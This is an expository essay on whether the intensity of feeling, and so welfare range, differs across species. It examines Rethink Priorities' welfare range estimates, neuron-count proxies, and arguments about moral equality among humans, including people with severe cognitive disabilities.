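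Evolution may rule out some extreme views, such as the activist Matt Ball's claim that an insect's most intense sensation would be "the palest hint of a feeling". Schukraft doubts that such a faint feeling could motivate an animal to do anything. One possible reply is that faint feelings are enough if an insect has no strong ones to compete with them, much as a mouse could rank its pleasures in the same order whether they were all faint or all intense. Schukraft answers that intensity and motivation normally go together, and that we would need an evolutionary explanation of how insects came to be an exception.

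He is equally skeptical of the opposite suggestion, explored by Brian Tomasik, that a few active pain neurons might feel like the worst thing in the world to an animal with a tiny brain. There is little evidence that the intensity of pain depends on the proportion of pain neurons that are active, or that small brains have a larger proportion active at once. An animal whose pains were all overwhelming would also be at a disadvantage, because they would keep it from making good decisions. But these arguments leave a very wide range of possibilities between the two extremes.

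### Whether richer emotions widen the range

Schukraft concludes that the abilities people call cognitive sophistication have mixed effects. Memory, foresight, self-awareness and reasoning about fairness can each make a pain milder or worse. He thinks emotional complexity is more likely to widen the range between the worst and best feelings, because it adds new states such as depression, grief and love. But if the worst bodily pain is −100 and a new kind of sadness goes no lower than −60, the sadness adds a new way to suffer without widening the range, unless it can also make the bodily pain worse.

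Studies of people suggest that emotional suffering can be at least as bad as physical suffering. Rethink Priorities cites a 2011 study in which people with severe depression lost about 80 percent of their well-being on average, nearly twice the loss from extreme pain or discomfort. But overall well-being depends on much more than the intensity of a feeling. Depression may score so low because it badly affects almost everything a person does, even if no single hour of it feels as bad as an hour with a kidney stone.

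Some components of depression also seem to require little intellect. In experiments in the 1960s, dogs given repeated electric shocks they could not avoid eventually stopped trying to escape and stayed still even when they had a way out. In 2017, Ries and colleagues exposed fruit flies to uncontrollable vibrations over several days. The flies made fewer voluntary movements and ate much less of a sweet substance than other flies, though their reflexes were unchanged. This makes it harder to assume that only a sophisticated mind can lose interest in what it used to enjoy, but it doesn't show that flies feel sad.

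Social animals can also be lonely. Chicks call more when they are alone, and a mouse in pain shows less pain behavior when another mouse stays close. So the social bonds that make isolation painful can also relieve pain.

The most extreme bodily pain may leave a being unable to feel sadness or shame. If so, richer emotions would leave the worst possible suffering unchanged but make ordinary suffering worse, since most pains are mild enough to be felt alongside other emotions. One species could therefore have a wider usual range of suffering than another without having a wider possible range.

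### How much the speed of experience matters

The total suffering in a pain depends on how long it lasts as well as how intense it is. In a separate report from July 2020, Rethink Priorities estimates that there is about a 70 percent chance that species differ in morally relevant ways in how fast they experience time. It suggests that songbirds and honeybees have two to ten times as many subjective moments per second as humans.

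Suppose a human feels a pain with an intensity of 10 for a minute. Multiplying intensity by seconds gives a total of 600. If a bee lives through five times as many moments in that minute, and each one counts, a pain of the same intensity totals 3,000 for the bee. A bee whose pain was only a fifth as intense as the human's would then suffer just as much in a minute. Counting moments this way would give more weight to animals with fast senses, many of which have tiny brains. Lower intensity might partly offset this effect, because an animal that lives through twice as many moments might learn the same lesson from a pain half as intense.

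One sign of fast senses is the frequency at which a flickering light starts to look steady. This is about 60 flickers a second for humans, 146 for a small bird called the pied flycatcher, and between 200 and 350 for honeybees, dragonflies and flies. But seeing a fast flicker is different from feeling that a pain lasts longer.

In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen argues that felt duration doesn't matter in itself. Beliefs about duration clearly don't, since someone who has six minutes of pain and thinks it lasted five is no better off. For felt duration to matter, time would have to feel slower during the pain, and he examines two theories of what that could mean.

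According to cognitivism, time seems to slow down when thoughts speed up relative to surrounding events. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, though it took only a few seconds. Mogensen sees no reason why a pain should be worse merely because the sufferer is thinking quickly. Rapid thoughts might change the pain's intensity, for example by drawing attention to it, but that is a different effect. Cognitivism also gives little reason to link the ability to see rapid flicker with felt time. In one experiment, people in a frightening free fall did not get better at seeing rapid changes.

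The other theory holds that experience consists of separate frames, like a film, and that time feels slower to a being with more frames per second. Mogensen asks why dividing the same minute of pain into more frames should make it worse. Perhaps a faster mind feels peaks that a slower one averages out. If a pain alternates between equal periods at intensity 2 and intensity 8, the slower mind might feel a steady 5. Some philosophers think that a pain's badness rises faster than its intensity. If it rose with the square of the intensity, the average badness would be 34 for the faster mind and 25 for the slower one. But a pain that stays at 5 would be no worse for the faster mind on this account.

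Another possibility is that each frame is a brief flash of experience, followed by a gap in which the being feels nothing. More frames could then fill the gaps with pain. If flashes and gaps normally take up equal time, filling every gap would at most double the pain. For a tenfold increase, the gaps would have to take up nine-tenths of waking life. Even then, the pain would be worse only because it filled more clock time, so felt duration would not matter in itself.

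Defenders of felt duration often appeal to an imagined computer that exactly reproduces a dead woman's brain activity and can replay her whole life in an hour or over decades. If each run contains the same experiences, each seems equally good or bad for the person who has them. Mogensen rejects this. He has no proof that every theory of felt duration must fail, but anyone who wants to count a bee's pain as five times greater because it feels longer should be able to identify the quantity that is multiplied.

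Even when duration is measured in clock time, it isn't obvious how to compare an intense pain with a long one. Rethink Priorities' *Dimensions of pain workshop summary and updated conclusions* describes a 2023 meeting of pain scientists and animal welfare scientists, who disagreed about this and had no compelling evidence to settle it. The organization favors presuming that a pain of at least moderate severity is worse overall than a more severe one if it lasts thousands of times longer. But it also recommends assigning about a 20 percent probability to the view that farmed animals' most severe harms are at least as bad for them as their longest ones.

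### What behavior and brain activity can show

Thomson's view implies that the same needle would hurt a newborn more than an adult. A newborn can't rate its pain, so a test of this has to rely on its behavior, body or brain, as with an animal.

Behavior is most informative when an animal has to choose. Shevlin (2021) suggests in *Felt unpleasantness* that unpleasant feelings, unlike reflexes, can be traded off against one another as an animal's needs change. A hungry rat might cross an electrified floor for a large meal but not for a small one. Researchers can measure how much shock an animal will endure for a reward, how much food it will give up, or how often it will press a lever.

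These trade-offs show how strongly an animal feels about one thing compared with another, but not how strongly it feels compared with a different animal. Rakover's rats might have gone back through the hatch at the same current even if everything had felt twice as bad to them. Rethink Priorities (2020) rejects the view that intensity is just strength of preference, which would leave no further fact to discover. It replies that this view reverses the explanation, since we prefer one pain to another because it hurts less.

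Other signs of pain vary between species. Mice urinate in a new place to mark territory, while rats do it out of fear. Prey animals tend to hide injuries from predators, so a quiet sheep may be in less pain than a yelping dog or may just be better at concealing it. Researchers have developed scales for reading pain in the faces of rats, mice, rabbits, horses and piglets, but the scales are coarse, and nobody knows how a score for a horse compares with the same score for a mouse.

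Heart rate, pupil size and hormone levels change with many things besides pain. Formulas that combine several such measures predict human pain better than any single one. But in a 2015 review, Cowen and colleagues found too little evidence to recommend any of them for widespread use as an objective measure, even in patients who can say how much they hurt.

Brain activity looks like a more promising measure of pain. Hu and Iannetti reported in 2019 that differences in how much pain people report correlate with differences in their gamma oscillations, which are fast rhythms of brain activity. Researchers have found similar links in mice and rats. These links may help researchers tell which of two mice is in more pain. They can't yet show whether a mouse is in more pain than a person, because the human scale relies on people's reports of their pain, which mice can't give. If a mouse's gamma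 activity is half as strong as a person's, its pain could be half as intense, or the signal could be weaker only because its brain is smaller.

Anatomical evidence gives some support to the view that other mammals can feel roughly as intensely as humans. The brain regions involved in human feelings have counterparts in other mammals, and much of the circuitry and chemistry is similar. Rethink Priorities infers that other mammals are more likely to have a range of intensity roughly like ours than a much narrower one. Similar circuits do not prove equal intensity, but someone who believes that a human can suffer a hundred times as intensely as a pig should be able to point to a difference that would explain it. The effects of intelligence are too mixed to do so. There is much less evidence about fish and insects, whose brains differ from ours far more.

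## Whether the amount of welfare can be estimated across species

The similarity between our brains and those of other mammals may be enough to reject extreme views about pigs, but it isn't enough to decide how a charity should divide its money between pigs, hens and carp, or between hens and people. Rethink Priorities tried to supply numbers for such decisions. *Rethink Priorities’ Welfare Range Estimates* (Fischer 2023) presents the results for 11 farmed species. The organization's researchers and their collaborators then revised the figures for *Weighing Animal Welfare* (2024), a book Fischer edited.

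The project assumes hedonism and that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. A species' welfare range then depends on how intense its pleasures and pains can be. With an estimate of that range, we can convert a judgment about how well a hen is doing, relative to what is possible for a hen, into units that also apply to people.

Rethink Priorities illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose that human welfare ranges from −50 to 50 and hen welfare from −5 to 5. A hen in a cage is halfway to her worst possible state, at −2.5, and a hen in a cage-free barn is a quarter of the way there, at −1.25. A hen is therefore 1.25 units better off in the barn than in the cage. A year in full health is worth 50 units to a human, so a year in the barn instead of the cage does as much good as 0.025 years of healthy human life. This is equivalent to averting 0.025 disability-adjusted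 life years (DALYs), a measure used in health economics.

The result also depends on where zero falls. If hens ranged from −9 to 1, their range would still be a tenth of ours, but moving a hen from halfway between zero and her worst state to a quarter of the way would raise her welfare by 2.25 units, or 0.045 DALYs.

### From traits to a number

Nobody can directly measure how intense a hen's pain is, so researchers began with theories of what feelings are for. Feelings may represent things as good or bad in a way that moves an animal to act, let it compare different options on a single scale, or help it learn. On each of these theories, animals that represent the world in more detail, make more complex decisions or have richer emotions might also have more intense feelings. *A theoretical approach to improving interspecies welfare comparisons* (Gaffney et al., 2023) sets out a general method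 for turning such ideas into estimates.

The first step is to list traits that could serve as proxies for the range of feeling. Rethink Priorities used more than a hundred, including social learning, parental care, boredom-like behavior and reversal learning. Reversal learning is the ability to switch to a new response when the old one stops bringing a reward. Reviewers then searched the scientific literature and judged whether each species has each trait.

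Duffy explains in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* how the team turned these judgments into scores. If the reviewers judged that a species "likely" has a trait, a computer program picks a probability between 0.75 and 1. For "lean yes" it picks one between 0.5 and 0.75, for "lean no" between 0.25 and 0.5, and for "likely no" below 0.25. If the reviewers found no evidence, the probability is zero. The program then uses that probability to decide at random whether the animal has the trait, and repeats the process 10,000 times. Traits the researchers were confident about count five times as much as the others.

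The program treats humans as having every trait and sets their welfare range at 1. Suppose the list has 12 high-confidence traits, worth 5 points each, and 40 others, worth 1 point each, so that humans score 100. An animal with 8 of the high-confidence traits and 15 of the others scores 55, and on the simplest model its welfare range is 0.55.

Two adjustments to the range follow. The first allows for the possibility that some animals live through more moments per second than we do. It assumes a 28 percent chance that the speed at which an animal can see flicker matters in this way, so the range for an animal that sees flicker twice as fast as a human would increase by about 28 percent. If Mogensen is right that felt duration doesn't matter in itself, this adjustment has little support. The second multiplies the range by the probability that the animal is sentient. Duffy's median probabilities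 are 0.97 for pigs, 0.90 for chickens, 0.33 for carp and 0.22 for black soldier flies, which farmers raise for animal feed.

### The published estimates

All figures below are shares of the human range. The first three columns of figures are from Rethink Priorities' 2023 post, the fourth is from Duffy's very similar set of results, and the last gives the means from the 2024 book. Fischer has since said that Rethink Priorities now endorses only the book's figures. The 2023 figures already account for the chance that the animal feels nothing.

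| Animal | 5th percentile, 2023 | Median, 2023 | 95th percentile, 2023 | Mean, 2023 | Mean, 2024 book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 | 0.484 | 0.44 |
| Chicken | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 | 0.326 | 0.40 |
| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 | 0.175 | 0.24 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 | 0.190 | 0.27 |
| Black soldier fly | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 | 0.044 | 0.073 |

The book's mean estimate for shrimp is about 40 percent higher than the 2023 mean. It is almost nine times the 2023 median, but most of that difference comes from comparing a mean with a median. The 2023 mean was already six times the median because some of the models produced very high values for shrimp.

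Much of the gap between pigs and carp comes from doubt about whether carp feel anything. Dividing each 2023 mean by Duffy's mean probability of sentience gives a rough estimate of an animal's welfare range if it is sentient. The results are about 0.52 for pigs, 0.37 for chickens, 0.39 for carp and 0.15 for black soldier flies, so a sentient carp would have about as wide a range as a sentient chicken. The 2023 means, which account for the probability of sentience, are the right figures for a charity that must act under uncertainty, but they are misleading as estimates of how much a carp can suffer.

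A welfare range leaves out how long an animal lives, so the estimates don't mean that three chickens are worth one person. An animal that lives 10 years and has a welfare range half a human's has a sixteenth of the lifetime capacity for welfare of a human who lives to 80.

The intervals are very wide. In the cage example, each hen gains an eighth of her range, and a DALY is worth half of the human range. The gain per hen is therefore 0.083 DALYs at the 2023 median, 0.0005 at the 5th percentile and 0.22 at the 95th. A campaign that moved a million hens for a year might do as much good as 500 years of healthy human life, or as much as more than 200,000 years. Duffy adds that the intervals assume the method is sound. Doubts about the method would make them wider.

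Rethink Priorities therefore treats the numbers as placeholders and puts more trust in some broader claims, which assume that hedonism is true and that the animals are sentient. It is 65 percent confident that the welfare ranges of humans and the vertebrates it studied are within a factor of ten of one another, and 70 percent confident that none of these nonhuman vertebrates has more than twice the welfare range of another. It is 60 percent confident that the invertebrates it studied are within a factor of a hundred of the nonhuman vertebrates.

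### Models that disagree about thinking

The 2023 figures average several models, which use the same evidence but make different assumptions about how intelligence affects feeling. The simplest model adds up an animal's traits, so each new ability widens its welfare range. Another cubes the total, which makes the gap between humans and animals much larger. A third follows Mill's idea that higher capacities bring higher pleasures. The "undiluted experience" model instead divides an animal's score for traits related to pleasure and pain by its score for cognitive traits, on the theory that a being that can put a bad experience in context feels it less. This is close to Akhtar's argument that pain is worse for animals that can't look past it. An equality model gives every species a range of 1, but Rethink Priorities left it out in 2023 because critics could accuse it of biasing the results in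 favor of animals.

To see how much the choice of model matters, suppose that a list has 40 traits related to pleasure and pain and 40 cognitive traits, all weighted equally. Pigs are known to have 30 of the traits related to pleasure and pain and 20 of the cognitive ones. Researchers then discover that pigs have ten more of the cognitive traits.

| Model | Pig's range before the discovery | Pig's range after it |
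|---|---|---|
| Sum of traits | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Cube of the sum | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Undiluted experience | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Equality | 1 | 1 |

Discovering that pigs are cleverer than we thought would widen our estimate of their welfare range under two of the four models, narrow it under a third and leave it unchanged under the fourth. More research on pigs could make the estimates more accurate, but it could not show which model to use. That choice depends on whether thinking intensifies or dampens feeling, and the evidence is mixed.

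The real estimates for pigs differ in the same way. On the model based on Mill's idea, pigs have between 0.23 and 0.49 of the human range, while the top of their overall interval, 1.03, comes from the undiluted model. So even a model that favors humans gives pigs at least a fifth of our range, which is some support for the claim that the two ranges are within a factor of ten. But both models start from the same list of traits, so their agreement is weak evidence if that list is a poor guide to intensity.

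The undiluted model also seems to rest on a confusion between the range of feelings a being can have and the range it usually has. Someone who has painkillers usually suffers less than someone who doesn't, but can still feel the same agony if they don't take one. The ability to put a pain in context may likewise reduce how much pain a being usually feels without reducing how much it can feel. A defender of the model could reply that some of this dampening is automatic in humans, so we can never feel the full pain. But this would have to be true even of the worst pains, during which we seem barely able to think.

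Scoring unknown traits as absent causes another problem for this model. The rule is meant to be cautious, and it does lower an animal's score when a model adds traits up. But the undiluted model divides by a number that gets smaller when a cognitive trait is unknown, so knowing less about an animal's intelligence increases its estimated welfare range. This may partly explain why shrimp have an upper bound above 1 when their median is 0.031.

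The book uses only three models, giving 60 percent of the weight to a simple sum of traits, 30 percent to a model based on neurophysiology and 10 percent to equality. It drops the undiluted model and adds the equality model. That model sets every welfare range at 1, so its 10 percent weight alone would give any animal that is certainly sentient a mean of at least 0.1. The fly's mean is 0.073, so the book's figures must allow for the chance that an animal isn't sentient. If the fly's chance of being sentient is close to Duffy's 2023 estimate of 0.29, the equality model contributes about 0.029, or about 40 percent of the fly's mean.

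These weights are hard to justify, and changing them affects the mean unevenly. Moving a fifth of the weight to a model on which animals have no welfare range would lower every mean by only a fifth, which defenders of the estimates cite as a sign that the estimates are robust. But the same arithmetic lets a model with high values dominate the mean. If one model gives a fly a welfare range of 0.001 and another gives it 1, equal weights produce a mean of about 0.5, and that mean would hardly change if the first model gave the fly a millionth instead. The view that a fly's feelings are extremely faint therefore has almost no effect on the mean unless most of the weight on the high model is moved elsewhere.

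### Neuron counts

A much simpler method is to count neurons. Pigs have about 0.5 percent as many as humans, chickens 0.24 percent, carp 0.016 percent and black soldier flies 0.0004 percent. If welfare range is proportional to the number of neurons, a pig's is about 1/190 of a human's instead of about half.

Rethink Priorities doubts that neuron counts are good proxies, but it gave them a ninth of the weight in its 2023 estimates because many people in its audience take them seriously. Including them lowered the pig's median only from 0.565 to 0.512, but it lowered the 5th percentile, the bottom of the published interval, from 0.199 to 0.005. Without neuron counts, these models would give little support to the view that a pig's worst pain is a hundredth as bad as ours.

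Counting neurons is appealing because it is fairly easy and doesn't require judgments about whether, for example, a hen gets bored. The objection is that most neurons have little to do with how things feel. Gaffney and colleagues point out that we would also need to know where the neurons are and how they connect. An elephant has about three times as many neurons as a human, so a simple count would give it about three times our welfare range, but nearly all of its neurons are in the cerebellum, which mainly helps to control movement. Leaving out the cerebellum avoids that result but requires a theory of which neurons matter, which the method was meant to make unnecessary.

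Even if we knew which neurons to count, it isn't clear why welfare range should rise in direct proportion to their number. If it rose with the square root instead, a pig's range would be 0.073 and a chicken's 0.049, roughly 14 and 20 times the figures that direct proportion gives. Extra neurons might also let an animal distinguish more sensations without making any of them stronger.

On another view, a large brain contains several conscious systems, so more neurons mean more subjects who suffer rather than more intense suffering. Rethink Priorities considers this a highly controversial philosophical thesis and left it out of its models.

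### Separating how well an animal does from how well it could do

Budolfson and Spears note that analysts of large policies routinely count the effects on human welfare but almost never count the effects on animals, partly because of prejudice and partly because they lack a method. Their formula multiplies how well a being is doing for its kind by an estimate of its potential for welfare. Separating the two is sensible because animal welfare scientists already know a good deal about how well a hen is doing for a hen, and others can estimate the hen's potential.

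But the potential is the disputed part. If a hen spends a year at 40 percent of her potential, her welfare for that year is about 0.13 using the 2023 median as her potential, and about 0.001 using her neuron count as a fraction of a human's. Two people who agree on the 40 percent can therefore disagree about her welfare by a factor of more than a hundred.

The formula is most useful for comparing ways of treating one species, because the potential then cancels out. It also works for two species with similar potentials when the difference in how they live is large. On the book's figures, a pig's range is only a tenth wider than a chicken's, so if a hen is much closer to her worst state than a pig is to its worst state, the hen is probably worse off.

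Other philosophers doubt that one number can describe an animal's mind. Jonathan Birch and colleagues distinguish five dimensions of animal consciousness: the richness of perception, the richness of evaluation, the unity of experience at one time, its continuity over time, and awareness of oneself. An octopus might score higher than a dog on perception but lower on unity. Leonard Dung likewise divides animal well-being into several dimensions instead of ranking all animals on a single scale.

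Such profiles are more informative than a single score, and they make it harder to assume that a cleverer animal has more of everything. But a charity choosing between the two animals must decide how much each dimension matters. Suppose the octopus scores 0.8 for perception and 0.3 for unity, and the dog scores 0.4 and 0.7. With equal weights, they tie at 0.55. If perception counts twice as much as unity, the octopus is ahead, and if unity counts twice as much, the dog is. The charity can rank the animals without weights only if one scores at least as high as the other on every dimension.

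### Whether the traits measure intensity

The most serious objection to the welfare range estimates is that the traits on the list may have little to do with how intense feelings are. Reversal learning is evidence that an animal is flexible, but not that a burn hurts it more than it would hurt a less flexible animal. Schukraft found that memory, foresight and self-awareness can each make suffering worse or milder, so it is odd to use a simple sum of traits, which always counts them in the same direction.

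Gaffney and colleagues concede that differences between species in the range of intensity are extremely difficult to measure. They therefore let experts give very low weight to any trait that is supposed to measure intensity directly, so that mistakes about it have little effect. But if hedonism is true, intensity is what they are trying to estimate, and giving these traits low weight makes the result depend mostly on traits that are only indirectly connected with intensity.

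Rethink Priorities replies that every trait on its list matters on some version of hedonism or some theory of what feelings do. Since nobody has an independent way to check the results, the organization thinks it is better to include too many traits than too few. But including irrelevant traits can change a species' score. Suppose only 20 traits matter and pigs have 18 of them, for a score of 0.9. If we add 80 irrelevant traits, of which pigs have 30, the score falls to 0.48.

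Rethink Priorities also suggests that human abilities mainly give us a greater variety of feelings, and that if hedonism is true, variety probably doesn't matter. This is plausible, but it is a reason to give less weight to the listed traits that only indicate variety. Removing those traits would probably narrow the gap between humans and other animals.

A second worry is that humans wrote the list. The program assumes that humans have every trait on it, so on a simple sum no animal can score higher than a human except through the adjustment for fast senses. Gaffney and colleagues give the example of emotional contagion, or catching another animal's mood. It may be a useful sign of feeling in a social species, but its absence should not count against a solitary octopus. They suggest comparing whole classes or families of animals, which may include both social and solitary species, and measuring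 every animal against an imaginary species that has the highest observed value for each trait. Humans would then no longer be the standard by definition. These changes help only with traits that someone has thought of, and people will probably still think first of traits that matter in their own lives.

The scoring also ignores differences of degree, so a hen and a human parent both count equally as showing parental care. Rethink Priorities considered scoring such traits by degree but saw no way to do so without introducing a bias towards humans. It accepts that finer scores could change the results a lot, for example if reversal learning had ten levels and shrimp reached only the second.

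Gaps in the evidence can matter just as much. *The Welfare Range Table*, which summarizes the literature review, reports many unknowns, especially about emotional traits, and notes that researchers rarely find evidence that an animal lacks a trait. Suppose a species has 40 of 100 traits and lacks 10, and nobody has looked for the other 50. It scores 0.4 if we treat the unknown traits as absent, 0.65 if we assume it has half of them, and 0.8 if we leave them out. Rethink Priorities treated unknown traits as absent, and suspects that carp and salmon score lower than pigs and chickens largely because scientists have studied these fish less.

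The scores may also be too high. Journals prefer surprising discoveries of animal intelligence to reports that an animal failed a test, and some of the experiments used very few animals. Rethink Priorities found so few negative results in its review that it accepts that a discount of 25 to 50 percent might be reasonable, but not one of 90 percent.

The organization ranks bees above salmon, with medians of 0.071 and 0.056, though it finds this ranking implausible itself. It left the ranking alone because the two intervals overlap almost entirely, people may be biased in favor of vertebrates, and it could see no principled way to adjust the scores. That is more honest than changing the numbers until they look right, but it also means that nobody should rely on small differences between species.

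Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* argues that people who reject hedonism should not dismiss the estimates altogether for leaving out knowledge, friendship and achievement. Pleasure and pain are a large part of welfare on most theories, it says, so a different theory would probably change the gap between humans and other animals by less than a factor of ten. Suppose that an animal has half of our range of feeling and none of these other goods. If the other goods make the human range three times as wide, the animal's share falls from 1/2 to 1/6. For it to fall to 1/20, they would have to make our range ten times as wide, and nine-tenths of that range would then have nothing to do with how we feel. Kagan might accept this, since he says that a person is incomparably better off than a mouse, but people who would give up a great deal of knowledge and achievement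 to avoid a month of agony probably should not accept it.

### The missing common unit

Even with a perfect list of traits, scientists would still need a unit of welfare that applies to both a pig and a hen. Farm workers cut off piglets' tails with heated clippers and remove about a third of a hen's upper beak with a hot blade. Both procedures cause acute pain and can leave permanently sensitive growths on the nerves. Scientists can compare a piglet's behavior after the procedure with its behavior before, or with that of other pigs, and can do the same for hens. These comparisons show how bad an injury is by the standards of each species, and usually give a ranking rather than an amount.

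Gaffney and colleagues consider it safe to assume that harms which look equivalent reduce each animal's welfare by about the same percentage of its range. On the book's figures, a harm that reduces welfare by 30 percent of the animal's range is a loss of 0.13 for the pig and 0.12 for the hen. But if docking a pig's tail reduces its welfare by only 20 percent of its range, the pig loses 0.09, and the hen's injury, still 30 percent of its range, is worse. Here the percentage matters more than the difference in range, and we have no better way to compare percentages across species than judging whether two injuries look alike.

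Money doesn't provide the missing unit either. *Monetizing Animal Welfare Impacts for Benefit–Cost Analysis* (Budolfson, Espinosa and colleagues, 2024) discusses how to include animals in economic analysis of policies. If a government values a DALY at $100,000, moving one hen from a cage to a barn for a year is worth $2,500 in the first example above and $4,500 in the second. We need to know how much welfare the hen gains before we can put a price on it. If the price is instead what people are willing to pay for her comfort, it measures how much they care about hens.

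One alternative is to ask experts which trade-offs between animals they would accept. An earlier report from Rethink Priorities describes this as simple and cheap. A biologist who would rather prevent an injury to one pig than injuries to three hens has in effect compared the welfare of the two species. But unless the biologist has evidence about how strongly pigs and hens feel, the answer only records an intuition, and experts may have the same biases as everyone else.

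When models disagree about an animal's welfare range, the average depends on which species is set at 1. Suppose we think it equally likely that a pig's range is a tenth of ours and that it is the same as ours. If humans are set at 1, the pig's average range is 0.55. If pigs are set at 1 instead, a human's range is either 10 or 1, with an average of 5.5, so the pig's is only about 0.18 of the human's. The pig now counts for a third as much as before, though the evidence and the odds are the same. Philosophers call this kind of puzzle the two-envelopes problem.

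The best defense of using humans as the standard is that we know from our own experience how intense human feelings are, so all the uncertainty is about the pig. This is reasonable if the models disagree only about pigs, but less convincing if they disagree about what makes any feeling intense, because they then disagree about our own feelings too. A geometric mean would avoid the conflict, since it gives the pig about 0.32 of our range whichever species we set at 1. But it is zero if any possibility is zero, so the slightest chance that carp feel nothing would mean giving carp no weight.

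## What unequal capacities imply among humans and for minds greater than ours

The welfare range estimates give every human a score of 1, although people differ in memory, foresight and many of the other abilities on the list. If those abilities give a person more at stake than a dog, they should also give some people more at stake than others. Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, describes the difficulty as finding a principle that ranks humans above other animals because of their greater cognitive capacities, yet gives all human persons the same basic status even though they have those capacities to different degrees. He calls this the Singer Problem, because Singer raised it against people who defend human privileges by pointing to human intelligence.

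Singer responds by giving up the ranking and putting humans first only when they have more at stake. Arneson replies that this brings back the elitism, since a creative genius has richer and more complex interests than an ordinary person, just as an ordinary person has richer ones than a baboon. How elitist the result is depends on the theory of welfare. A genius has no special claim if only the amount of pleasure matters, but if the greatest intellectual achievements far outweigh all lesser satisfactions, most people's interests will count for little beside those of a few.

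A defender could reply that capacity for welfare rises steeply with cognitive capacity at first and then levels off. Suppose, for illustration, that a dog scored 5 on a measure of cognitive capacity, c, and most humans scored between 90 and 110. If capacity for welfare were proportional to c, a human at the top of that range could have 22 percent more welfare than one at the bottom. If capacity for welfare were instead proportional to c/(c + 10), the difference would be only 2 percent, although a human who scored 100 could still have 2.7 times as much welfare as a dog.

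Something like this may well be true of friendship, which requires some understanding of other people but doesn't obviously get better as the friends get cleverer. It is less plausible for scientific achievement. The curve also shrinks the differences among humans without removing them, and a defender would need evidence that it levels off near the human level rather than far below or above it.

### Lines that all persons are meant to pass

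John Rawls tried to derive exact equality from capacities that vary. On his account, people are equals because they can form a conception of what is good and have a sense of justice, at least to some minimum degree. He called this a range property, meaning that everyone who meets the minimum has it equally, however much their capacities differ. Arneson compares such views to a theory on which being tall is good and everyone over six feet is a first-class citizen. If height matters, it is unclear why people who are seven feet tall don't rank higher still. He adds that Rawls never says where the range begins.

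Some philosophers have therefore looked for a capacity that doesn't come in degrees. Harry Frankfurt proposed that persons have second-order volitions, meaning that they want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. Arneson imagines deer that feel a passing revulsion at their desire to graze during the mating season and briefly want it to stop moving them. Unlike ordinary deer, these deer have a second-order volition, but that is hardly a reason to call them persons.

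Followers of Kant often appeal to the capacity to set goals for oneself. Arneson's counterexample is a being that sets only three goals in its life, one per decade, and each time the goal is to have lunch now. This being has the capacity, but what seems to matter in a person is the ability to choose sensibly among goals, at a reasonable pace and in light of complicated considerations. People plainly have that ability to different degrees.

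Many defenders of a line for moral status accept that it is blurred and see no harm in that. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* replies that a blurred zone has edges, and that their exact position is as hard to justify as that of a sharp line. The paper concludes that any theory of status needs a line, but that a line nobody can justify should not make a large difference to how much a being counts.

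In the paper's illustration, a dolphin has the relevant capacity to degree 4, a three-year-old to degree 6 and an adult to degree 10, and the threshold is 5. Since nothing shows that the threshold should be 5 rather than 4 or 6, the child's interests should count only moderately more than the dolphin's. If the child and the adult are equals, the adult's interests should also count only moderately more than the dolphin's. We can rank adults far above dolphins only by ranking them well above three-year-olds too, which hardly anyone will accept.

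The argument's weak point is its assumption that an arbitrary line can justify only a small difference. Laws often make large differences depend on arbitrary lines, as when a country lets people vote at eighteen but not at seventeen. But a legislature has to choose some age and may choose a convenient one, whereas how much a dolphin matters presumably doesn't depend on what is convenient for us. The argument seems right about status, but it doesn't show that dolphins and adult humans have similar amounts at stake, since an adult human could still lose far more by dying.

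Kagan openly relies on convenience in his reply on normal variation. Elmore (2022), in *Review of How to Count Animals, more or less*, explains that Kagan combines his hierarchy with what he calls practical realism, the idea that moral rules must be simple enough for people to use. Tracking every small difference in capacity would be too cumbersome, so he settles for half a dozen or so levels, with all ordinary adults on the same one. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* points out that this brings back the lines between levels that Kagan's view otherwise avoids.

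It also makes human equality depend on our limitations. Arneson considers a similar proposal, on which we treat people as equals because we are unreliable and biased judges of one another's rationality. He doubts that this is all most people mean by equality. He thinks his right to live as he chooses counts as much as anyone's, though nobody disputes that many people are more intelligent than he is. And if someone invented a cheap and accurate test of rationality, the practical reason for ignoring the differences would be much weaker.

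### People with severe cognitive disabilities

Some people have cognitive disabilities so severe that they will never speak or make long-term plans. Philosophers often use them as test cases and assume that their lives contain little welfare. This is a mistake about both how much welfare they have and how much they can have. A woman who has never spoken may love music, recognize her sister's footsteps and enjoy most of her days, while a highly intelligent man may be miserable for years. If hedonism is true, her disability alone does not show that she feels less than he does, because memory and foresight can make suffering either worse or milder. On an objective list theory, she lacks some goods but may have others, such as love, in abundance.

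Kagan's levels do not give everyone the protection that people usually want from human equality. According to Elmore, people with severe disabilities count for more on Kagan's view than animals with similar minds, because they could have had the capacities of a person, but they still count for less than other adults.

Singer's view fully protects humans without normal cognitive capacities against pain, since it counts equal suffering equally. But in Cato Unbound's *Why Care About Equality?* (2006), he admits that what equal consideration implies about killing them is "very much at odds" with common convictions. Any view that measures the wrong of killing only by what the victim loses also conflicts with those convictions, if some victims have a smaller stake in their futures.

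One could instead say that being human matters in itself. Robert Nozick suggested that the members of any species may be entitled to favor their own kind. Arneson objects that this would only permit us to favor humans, while the equality of all humans requires an obligation. If favoring one's own species were an obligation, a Martian who wanted to save ten ordinary humans rather than one Martian with dementia would have a duty to save the Martian.

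In *More Equal than Others* (2024), Raffael Fasel argues that the law should give equal fundamental rights to every member of a qualifying species, whatever the individual's abilities. He would extend these rights beyond humans and considers the great apes good candidates. Cochrane (2026), in *In defence of sentient rights*, replies that species matters no more morally than eye color. He also worries that Fasel's test of political feasibility would favor animals that people like, such as chimpanzees, over the chickens and pigs that suffer most. Cochrane would give equal basic rights to every sentient being, meaning any being whose experiences can be good or bad for it.

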